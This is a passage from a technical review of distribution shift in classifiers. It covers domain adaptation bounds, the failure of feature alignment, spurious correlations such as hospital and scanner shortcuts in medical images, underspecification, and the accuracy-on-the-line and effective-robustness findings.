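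The developer can estimate the divergence without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. This domain classifier must be able to pick out any region where two members of H disagree. If the best such classifier has error rate e on an equal mix of source and target inputs, then ½ d = 1 − 2e. The divergence is zero when the classifier does no better than guessing (e = 50%), and ½ d reaches its maximum of 1 when it makes no errors.

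Suppose a classifier has 95% accuracy on the source, the best domain classifier is wrong 35% of the time, and some classifier in H has errors on the two domains that add up to 5%. Then ½ d is 0.30, and the bound on target error is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.40, which guarantees only 60% accuracy. If the domain classifier were wrong only 5% of the time, ½ d would be 0.90 and the bound would be 1.00, which any classifier satisfies.

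These figures also leave out sampling error. The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating the divergence from finite samples, and this term is very large for models of realistic size. For a linear probe on 2,048 features, with 10,000 unlabelled examples from each domain, it is about 8, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 500 million examples from each domain. The term is a worst-case figure, so it probably overstates the actual sampling error by a lot, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to use it.

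The distance d in the bound is also an unreliable measure of how hard a shift is to handle. In the photograph example, the share of night pictures rises from 10% to 90%. If H contains two classifiers that agree on every day photograph and disagree on every night photograph, ½ d is at least 0.80 and the bound is nearly useless, even though importance weighting still works. In the example with odd and even numbers, ½ d for cut-off classifiers is only 0.01, because any interval contains almost equal numbers of both, yet no learner is guaranteed to do better than chance. Johansson and colleagues make the same criticism, using an example in which a standard distance between distributions is smaller for a pair that barely overlaps than for a pair in which the source fully covers the target. They propose a bound that measures missing coverage instead.

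The bound also doesn't predict how models will rank on new data. For a fixed H, ½ d + λ is the same for every classifier, 0.35 in the example above. Two classifiers with source errors of 5% and 10% therefore have upper limits of 40% and 45% on their target errors, so the second could still do better on the target. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues retested kept almost the same order, which the bound doesn't explain.

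### The term that needs target labels

λ includes an error rate on the target, so measuring it requires target labels, and a developer who had enough of those could simply measure the classifier's own target error. The odd and even numbers show that λ cannot be inferred from anything else. If the even numbers all have label 0, then a classifier that always predicts 0 is perfect on both domains, and λ = 0. If they all have label 1, the best that a cut-off can do is to get every odd number right and 99 of the 100 even numbers wrong (or the reverse), so λ = 0.99. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases. In the second case, the bound for the classifier that always predicts 0 is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and its target error is indeed 100%.

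Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use such constructions to work out which assumptions a guarantee needs. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, without assuming covariate shift, and that assumption cannot replace either of them. Any error bound that a developer can compute from unlabelled data must therefore replace λ with some other assumption.

λ refers to the best classifier in H. It can be large even when people can do the task themselves in both domains, as with cats in photographs and cartoons, because the rule they use may not be in H. People often overlook this when they assume that λ is small. With a linear read-out on fixed features, λ depends on whether those features separate the classes in the same way in both domains. In biology, it is difficult even to judge whether people could do the task in both domains. Orouji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Domain adaptation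 in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*, warn that researchers have hardly studied whether biological domains are "adaptable", and that adapting a model between domains that aren't adaptable can make it worse.

### When aligning the features backfires

The bound led to a method for training classifiers. Source error and divergence are both measurable, so a developer can train a feature extractor to reduce them together. In the adversarial version, a second network is trained to distinguish source features from target features, while the extractor is trained to make them indistinguishable. The developer has to assume that λ stays small during training.

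*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both domains, so λ = 0.

Now let the extractor add 1 to every negative input and subtract 1 from every positive input. Both domains then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the source input −0.25, with label 1, and the target input 1.75, with label 0, both have the feature value 0.75. The labels conflict across the rest of the range too, since source examples have label 1 above ½ and label 0 below it, while target examples have the reverse. Any prediction at a given value is therefore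 right for one domain and wrong for the other, so a read-out's two error rates add up to 100%. A read-out with 5% source error has 95% target error. The bound still holds because aligning the features raised λ from 0 to 1, but the developer sees only the other two terms, which are both low.

Johansson and colleagues describe a related problem in which good aligned features exist but nothing in the data identifies them. Each input is a point in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The source occupies the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. On the source, "upper" and "left" always go together, so a read-out can predict the label perfectly from either coordinate. Each coordinate is also distributed identically in the two domains. An extractor that keeps only the vertical coordinate therefore minimises source error and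 divergence just as well as one that keeps only the horizontal coordinate, but the first gives zero target error and the second gives 100%.

Aligned features are bound to cause errors when the classes have different proportions in the two domains. If the features have the same distribution in both, the read-out predicts each class equally often in both. Suppose that half the patients are ill in the source and 5% in the target, as in the earlier screening example. A read-out that calls a share p of patients ill has a source error of at least |0.50 − p| and a target error of at least |p − 0.05|, which add up to at least 45 percentage points whatever p is. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower limit of this kind, which also covers features that are only partly aligned:

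ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The inequality applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. In this example it gives a bound of about 10 points, which is looser than the direct count.

They also trained a small adversarial network on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, each with different proportions of the ten digits. In all four transfers between collections that they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. One would expect this from the theory, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of class proportions from other differences between the collections. *Invariant Risk Minimization*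 (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a different way of training, also constructs a problem in which alignment does worse than random guessing while plain training on the source would have worked.

### When no single classifier suits every domain

In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data and so cannot estimate how far the target distribution diverges from the training distribution. One way to get a guarantee is to apply the i.i.d. assumption to domains, treating the training domains and the new domain as independent draws from one population. The number of domains then acts as a sample size, which is only five for the tumour slides. The guarantee covers average performance across new hospitals, not performance at any particular one.

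*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework to study concept shift between domains, which it calls posterior drift. The name comes from domain adaptation, where Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, analysed posterior drift both alone and combined with covariate shift. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether the same sentence is positive. No classifier given only the sentence can agree with both, so λ is usually large under posterior drift.

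Their remedy is to give the classifier metadata, some information m about the domain, along with the input x. They compare the best possible classifier that sees only x, which they call pooled, with the best possible classifier that sees both. Two quantities determine the size of the gap:

- γ is the margin: for every x and m, the most likely label is more probable than the runner-up by at least γ.
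- ε is the disagreement rate: if two values of m are drawn independently for the same input, the best labels differ with probability at least ε.

The pooled classifier's error rate is then higher by at least γε/2. Suppose two regions are equally common, and 90% of people in one call a drink "soda" while 90% in the other call it "pop". The margin is 0.8 and the disagreement rate is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at least 20 percentage points. The actual gap is 40 points, because a classifier that has the region as an input is wrong 10% of the time and one that doesn't is wrong half the time. More training data can't close this gap, since both are already the best possible classifiers for their inputs.

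The theorem compares ideal classifiers, and the gains from real metadata may be much smaller. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the Amazon product reviews from WILDS, training on 1,252 reviewers and testing on 1,334 new ones. The metadata for each review was a sample of 20 other reviews by the same person, without star ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. These gains are not much larger than the variation between training runs. Either a person's writing style reveals little about how generously they rate products, or the model didn't learn the connection.

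The effect was far larger in a second experiment, on sentences whose annotators often disagreed. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5% when the model also saw a profile of the annotator. But the profile lists twelve traits, including age, income, politics and region, which may be enough to identify an individual. So the increase is evidence about new annotators only to the extent that the people in the test set were absent from training.

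If one classifier is the best possible in every domain, metadata has no value in principle. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is true of most image benchmarks, where a picture of a dog is labelled "dog" whatever its style, and that it explains why ordinary training on pooled data is so hard to beat there. Metadata can still help a read-out that is too simple. Suppose the correct cut-off is 1 for inputs between 0 and 2, which come from one domain, and 5 for inputs between 4 and 6, which come from another. A single rule can cover both domains because the ranges don't overlap, but a linear read-out has only one cut-off, so it needs the domain as an extra input.

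They found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers on frozen features from three of four image styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. Adding a short description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small version of DINOv2, a feature extractor pretrained on unlabelled images, and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large version.

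## Why do accurate classifiers fail on new inputs?

One common reason accurate classifiers fail on new inputs is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that helps on the training distribution but weakens or reverses elsewhere. For example, if most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier may learn to use grass to identify cows and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Ordinary training encourages this because it uses any feature that lowers the average error on the training examples.

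### An example with two features

Suppose two classes are equally common and the classifier sees two yes-or-no features. The core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, in training and everywhere else. The spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time in training. Given the label, the two features are independent, so 1,000 typical training examples divide as follows:

| | Spurious feature agrees with label | Spurious feature disagrees |
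|---|---|---|
| Core feature agrees with label | 760 | 40 |
| Core feature disagrees | 190 | 10 |

We can measure the strength of each feature as evidence in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the feature agrees with the label. This gives ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 for the core feature and ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for the spurious one. Because the features are independent given the label, the best rule gives each value a plus or minus sign according to the class its feature points to, adds the two, and predicts the class that matches the sign of the sum. Logistic regression would learn these weights from enough data. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the rule always predicts the class the spurious feature points to. This is the right choice in training, because when the two features disagree, the spurious one is right in 190 cases out of 230.

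| How often the spurious feature agrees with the label | Best training rule | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 95% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 5% (reversed) | 5% | 80% |

More training data from the same source would not help, because the rule is already the best possible one for that source. It would also score 15 percentage points higher than the alternative on a held-out test set from that source. The model with the higher in-distribution accuracy therefore has the lower out-of-distribution accuracy, which was not the case among the retested ImageNet models.

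The classifier's confidence can also be misleading. When both features point to the same class, the log-odds add up to 4.33, or about 99% confidence, and in training this confidence is accurate. After the reversal, the classifier is still about 99% confident in these cases but is right in only 17% of them.

### When the core feature would have been enough

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call it a structural failure when the rule people want cannot also be the most accurate one on the training distribution. They point out that many tasks have no such conflict. People can usually name an animal from its shape alone, so a classifier could ignore the background without losing any accuracy.

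In the two-feature example, this would mean that the core feature always agrees with the label. If the spurious feature does too, a rule based on either one gets a perfect score in training and on the test set. Since both rules are equally accurate, other properties of the training procedure determine which one the classifier learns.

One such property is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. They tested for this bias on images that stack a handwritten digit on a small colour photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck.

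Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy on images that paired a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, using only the digit. Swapping in random digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while swapping in random vehicles had no effect. The photographs did contain usable information, since one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone. Relying on the digit is reasonable here because it is the more reliable cue for these networks. But in a second experiment, on artificial data, a simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while several complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% with that feature removed. In this case, simplicity bias (the tendency to rely on simple features) reduced accuracy even on inputs from the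 training distribution.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to find networks that use the vehicle half of the same images, so this preference is not a limit on what networks can represent.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a similar preference arises in a small two-layer network trained in the standard way. The correct label depends only on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples have little effect on further training, which slows the learning of the correct rule. By the end of training, accuracy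 is close to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and close to 0% where it fails, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

The theorem applies only when the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if that share stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule without forgetting the shortcut. Methods that refit only the last layer depend on the network having learned both.

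The amount of training data can therefore affect which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this by treating learning as data compression. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = L + N · D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose a rule based on a bird's shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one based on the background, but needs half a bit less per example for corrections. The shape rule then needs fewer bits in total only when there are more than 20,000 training examples.

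But more data doesn't always favour the core feature. With still more examples, a network can benefit from learning a complicated cue that identifies each image's source, if knowing the source improves predictions. Marty and colleagues tested both transitions on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the features that networks relied on changed in the order the theory predicts. In their account, simplicity bias is harmful when the shortcut is simpler than the core feature and protective when the shortcut is more complex.

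### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Simplicity bias may still leave several rules that fit equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently on other data, and the developer cannot use the test score to choose between them.

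D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested all 50 on ObjectNet and on ImageNet photographs altered in various ways.

| Test set | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
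| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated ImageNet images | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet images with very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. The correlation between ordinary test score and accuracy on the pixelated images was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the test score did not help identify which networks would handle pixelation better.

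The random seed explains why accuracy varied between networks, but not why it fell on average. On pixelated images, all 50 networks scored about 56 points below their ImageNet accuracy, and a favourable seed reduced that loss by only a few points. The seed hardly affected accuracy on ObjectNet, the one natural shift in the table. D'Amour and colleagues consider the experiment a conservative test, because changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally accurate models.

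Underspecification also affects simple models. In a study of genetic prediction, the same team built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure from data on British patients. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so the team varied which variant each model used from each cluster. The models did about equally well on other British patients, but their results varied far more among non-British patients. The two sets of results were only weakly correlated (0.135).

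### Backgrounds in animal photographs

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in 2020 to test whether a classifier depends on the background. They pasted cut-out photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, the same rate as in the two-feature example. A network trained in the ordinary way averaged 97% accuracy but reached only 60% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

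The images are composites, so changing the background changes neither the bird nor its correct label. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a training method that uses labels for the four groups achieves 90.5% accuracy on the worst group. A network of this kind can therefore recognise most of the birds without help from the background.

Lynch and colleagues also made a harder test from computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. They used two sets of training images. In one set, 97% of each breed's pictures have a background used only for that breed, and in the other, 87% do. In the test images, every breed appears on a background that was used for another breed in training, so a classifier that used only the background would get every image wrong. A small network with ordinary training, starting from ImageNet features, scored between 66% and 72% on the three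 versions of this test. It was therefore using the dogs as well as the backgrounds, which shows that the total dependence on one feature that Shah and colleagues found in their artificial datasets doesn't occur with all realistic images.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested classifiers on unedited photographs from 20 camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture automatically when an animal passes. The background at each camera barely changes, so a classifier can learn which animals go with which scene. The classifiers did well on new pictures from the cameras used in training, but they made at least twice as many errors at new locations. This was still true when the pictures were cropped to the animal, so the wider scene can't be the only cause. New locations also differ in lighting, distance and viewing angle.

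### Hospitals and scanners as shortcuts

A classifier can use the source of a medical image as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

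A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first figure is inflated, because ranking patients only by which of the two hospitals they came from, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861. When the network was tested on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The Indiana result is no worse than either, so the network seems to have been about as good at finding pneumonia there as at the hospitals it was trained on.

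The hospital is also easy to recognise from the image. A second network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right, but the network could identify the hospital from most parts of the image alone.

Zech and colleagues then directly varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

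| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more informative, but the Indiana score did not improve. The Indiana score may even have fallen, but the Indiana data include only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

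The problem persists even when training uses data from a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia rates differed between the two groups. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with the colours inverted.

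Even scanners of the same model can leave a recognisable signature in their images. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied a newer technique that uses laser pulses and ultrasound to image blood in tissue. They used scans of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs), from two machines of the same model. After extensive correction for known differences between the machines, a network could still identify which machine had produced a scan with an AUROC of 1.0, or 0.98 from patches covering about 1% of the image.

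The machine's signature did not harm the diagnosis when both machines had scanned the same proportion of ill people. Bender and colleagues trained other networks on data in which the machine and the disease were correlated at 0.5. With equal group sizes, this means that one machine scanned 75% of the ill people and 25% of the healthy ones. These networks did well when the test data had the same correlation and steadily worse as it weakened and reversed. Some bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25. The disease (AUROC about 0.77) was much harder to detect than the machine, which probably made the networks more likely to rely on the machine's signature. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so identical versions might have less distinct signatures.

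### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

Bender and colleagues describe a shortcut as an attribute, such as the scanner, that has both utility (how well it predicts the label) and detectability (how well a network can recover it from the input). The scanner was detectable in all their experiments, but it became harmful only when the choice of training data made it useful for predicting the label. They took the terms from Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, whose auditing method, G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing), measures both quantities for each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's age or the clinical site. The results point to possible shortcuts before anyone relies on a classifier trained on the data.

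In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the hospital would rank high on both measures. A developer can reduce its utility by balancing the data, as in the middle row of the table, though this usually means discarding examples. Reducing detectability is harder when the cue is spread across the whole image, as with Bender and colleagues' scanners, but easy when it is confined to one place. In Hyper-Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, normal images have a green thumbnail in the lower-left corner, while abnormal ones usually have a black thumbnail or none. The developers of *MAPSeg*, a system for outlining polyps, covered that corner with a black square in every image.

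An audit of this kind can check only recorded attributes, and external validation does not expose every shortcut either. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that has learned to look for the tube may do well at any hospital that treats patients the same way, but it will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed labels

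A classifier can also fail because the new inputs are unlike anything in its training data, even if no correlation has weakened or reversed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning. The copies performed similarly on the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, which had fewer test images, their scores varied more than the smaller sample could explain. The training data had not determined how the networks should classify images from that camera.

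This cause can be hard to tell from a spurious correlation by accuracy alone. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* tested a network trained to distinguish COVID-19 X-rays from normal ones, with all the normal training images taken from a single database. When the normal test images came from a different database, the network labelled practically all of them as COVID-19, giving a specificity of 0.00 and an accuracy of 48%. It may have learned to recognise the first database instead of healthy lungs, or the new images may have been too unfamiliar for it to classify sensibly.

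The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the training data contain some exceptions to a spurious correlation, such as waterbirds on land, a developer can give those examples more weight. With an entirely new type of camera, there are no such examples to weight, so importance weighting fails, as it did when no training photographs were taken at night.

Labels can also change meaning. Zech and colleagues' software marked a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the labels from the other two sources followed stricter standards. The same image could therefore be positive at one hospital and negative at another. Even a classifier that used only the appearance of the lungs would be marked wrong on some images.

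Spurious correlations and changed labels can both count as concept shift, since P(y | x) may change in either case. In the two-feature example, the right prediction for a given pair of features changes after the reversal, but the core feature keeps the same relationship to the label, so a rule based on that feature is 80% accurate both before and after. When the labels follow different standards, as with the two annotators who disagreed about the same sentence, there may be no single rule that works well for both. Better features can't fix that, so the developer has to choose one definition of the disease or tell the classifier which definition applies.

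## Does higher test accuracy predict higher accuracy under shift?

In the two-feature example, higher test accuracy went with lower accuracy after the shift, but this was not the case among the retested ImageNet models. Developers usually choose the model that scores best on familiar data, so it matters which case is more typical. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models and found that, on most of the shifts tested, models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data.

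### A line through thousands of models

For each shift, Miller and colleagues trained a set of models on one distribution and plotted each model's test accuracy on that distribution against its accuracy on the shifted one. The points usually fell close to a straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line.

The relationship between test accuracy and accuracy under shift is closest to a straight line when both are rescaled with the probit transform. Without rescaling, a trend that is straight at 60% has to bend near the top, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The transform avoids this by replacing each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%.

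R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores, on this scale, that the line accounts for:

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, its rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, its rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
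| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photos (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photos (models trained from scratch) | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The type of model made little difference to the relationship between accuracy on the two test sets. Logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which labels a new image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. So did networks whose training was stopped early and networks trained on only 1% of the training images. All of these models were less accurate on both test sets than fully trained deep networks.

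Bounds like the one Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved can predict the OOD score precisely only if it is close to the ID score. On these datasets, the ID score still predicted the OOD score, even though the two were often far apart.

A high R² partly reflects how widely the models' accuracies vary. The best network that Recht and colleagues tested scored 26 points higher than AlexNet on ImageNet, and a line can fit a range that wide almost perfectly without helping much to choose between two models half a point apart. Fitting the line also requires scoring some models on labelled data from the new source, though *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which pairs of models agree, which can be measured without labels, often follows a similar line.

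### Why the points might form a line

Miller and colleagues show that a line can arise in a simple setting. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each form a round cloud in d dimensions, with centres μ and −μ and the same spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, so the expression inside Φ is the probit-scaled accuracy.

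Now suppose that the shift multiplies μ by a, adds a step of length b in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by c. Substituting the new values gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (a/c) · probit(ID accuracy) + (b/cσ) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

The term with a/c is linear. The other term depends on how closely the classifier's weights point along Δ. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and soon becomes negligible. With a = 0.7 and c = 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy would have about 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 80% would have about 72%.

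This works only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. The two are related in the two-feature example, because the shift reverses the feature that training favours. Miller and colleagues mention two similar exceptions. An adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that hurts some of them much more than others. Pretraining data may also contain information about the shift, which could put a model above the line.

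The linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy under shift can also disappear if the shift changes the shape of the data distribution. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, so that it varied most in the directions where the pictures vary most. The theory predicts this difference, but it assumes data that vary equally in every direction, which real photographs don't. Developers also can't use it to tell in advance whether the linear relationship will hold for a given new hospital or camera.

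### Effective and relative robustness

If higher ID accuracy usually brings higher OOD accuracy, a better score on new data doesn't show that a method has made a model less sensitive to the shift. The method may just have made the model more accurate everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore define **effective robustness** as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. The line comes from ordinary models, which have an effective robustness of about zero. **Relative robustness** compares a model f′, trained with some intervention, with the same model f trained without it:

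τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues published a line in plain percentages: acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2. A model with 80% on ImageNet should therefore score 68.6% on the new photographs. Suppose an ordinary model does exactly that, and a developer tries three ways to improve it:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Line predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
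|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 | – |
| A | 80% | 70.0% | 68.6% | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| B | 84% | 72.0% | 73.0% | −1.0 | +3.4 |
| C | 70% | 59.0% | 57.5% | +1.5 | −9.6 |

B is the best choice for classifying the new photographs, even though its effective robustness is negative. C has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy of the four on both test sets. This is why Taori and colleagues say a useful intervention should have both effective and relative robustness, and here only A does.

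A's gain of 1.4 points is also small enough to need caution. With 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error on a score of 70% is about 0.9 points either way. AlexNet, which has no special robustness, scored 44.0%, which is 1.5 points above the 42.5% predicted by the same line. One reason may be that the line is fitted to plain percentages, which a straight line fits less well over a wide range. Taori and colleagues fit their line to log-odds, a scale much like the probit one.

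They applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used techniques meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet well (r² = 0.95), even though classifiers of the time lost 40 points or more on it. Most of the robustness techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, so the models that used them scored higher on shifted data mostly because they were more accurate in general.

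Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. Among high-accuracy models, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A network trained on 300 million images collected by Google had −0.2, so more data alone isn't enough to improve effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise notes that enlarging a training set without changing its distribution does not change effective robustness.

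Taori and colleagues also found real models like C. They took short runs of video frames that look almost the same to a person and scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst in each run. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such collection. But among those built on ResNet-50, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, which means that on average they were right less often on the worst frame than an ordinary ResNet-50, even though their answers changed less from frame to frame.

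### The effect of pretraining on the line

Miller and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on another dataset. On the CIFAR-10 and satellite tasks, these networks did better on both test sets, but their two accuracies fell on the same line as those of networks trained from scratch. On the camera-trap photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining could help a network handle new viewpoints, because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles while each camera trap has only one. That would help less with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

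ImageNet includes the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a network trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on them (zero-shot prediction). Such networks lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and a replica of its test set than the usual linear trend predicts. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, which fits a model to that dataset's peculiarities. The zero-shot networks still did somewhat worse on the replica, so its pictures are probably also harder for current methods.

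### Tumour slides and the missing trade-off

On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour slides, accuracy at a new hospital did not closely track accuracy at the training hospitals. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread was just as wide after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed can't be the whole cause. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't help. Heavy data augmentation (altering the training images) reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

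One possible cause is that many test images resemble one another. Patches from the same slide share its stain and scanner, so a model that gets one wrong is likely to get others from that slide wrong too. A test set of many thousands of patches therefore behaves like a much smaller one. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with a CIFAR-10 test set made from many altered copies of a few pictures, OOD scores became much more variable.

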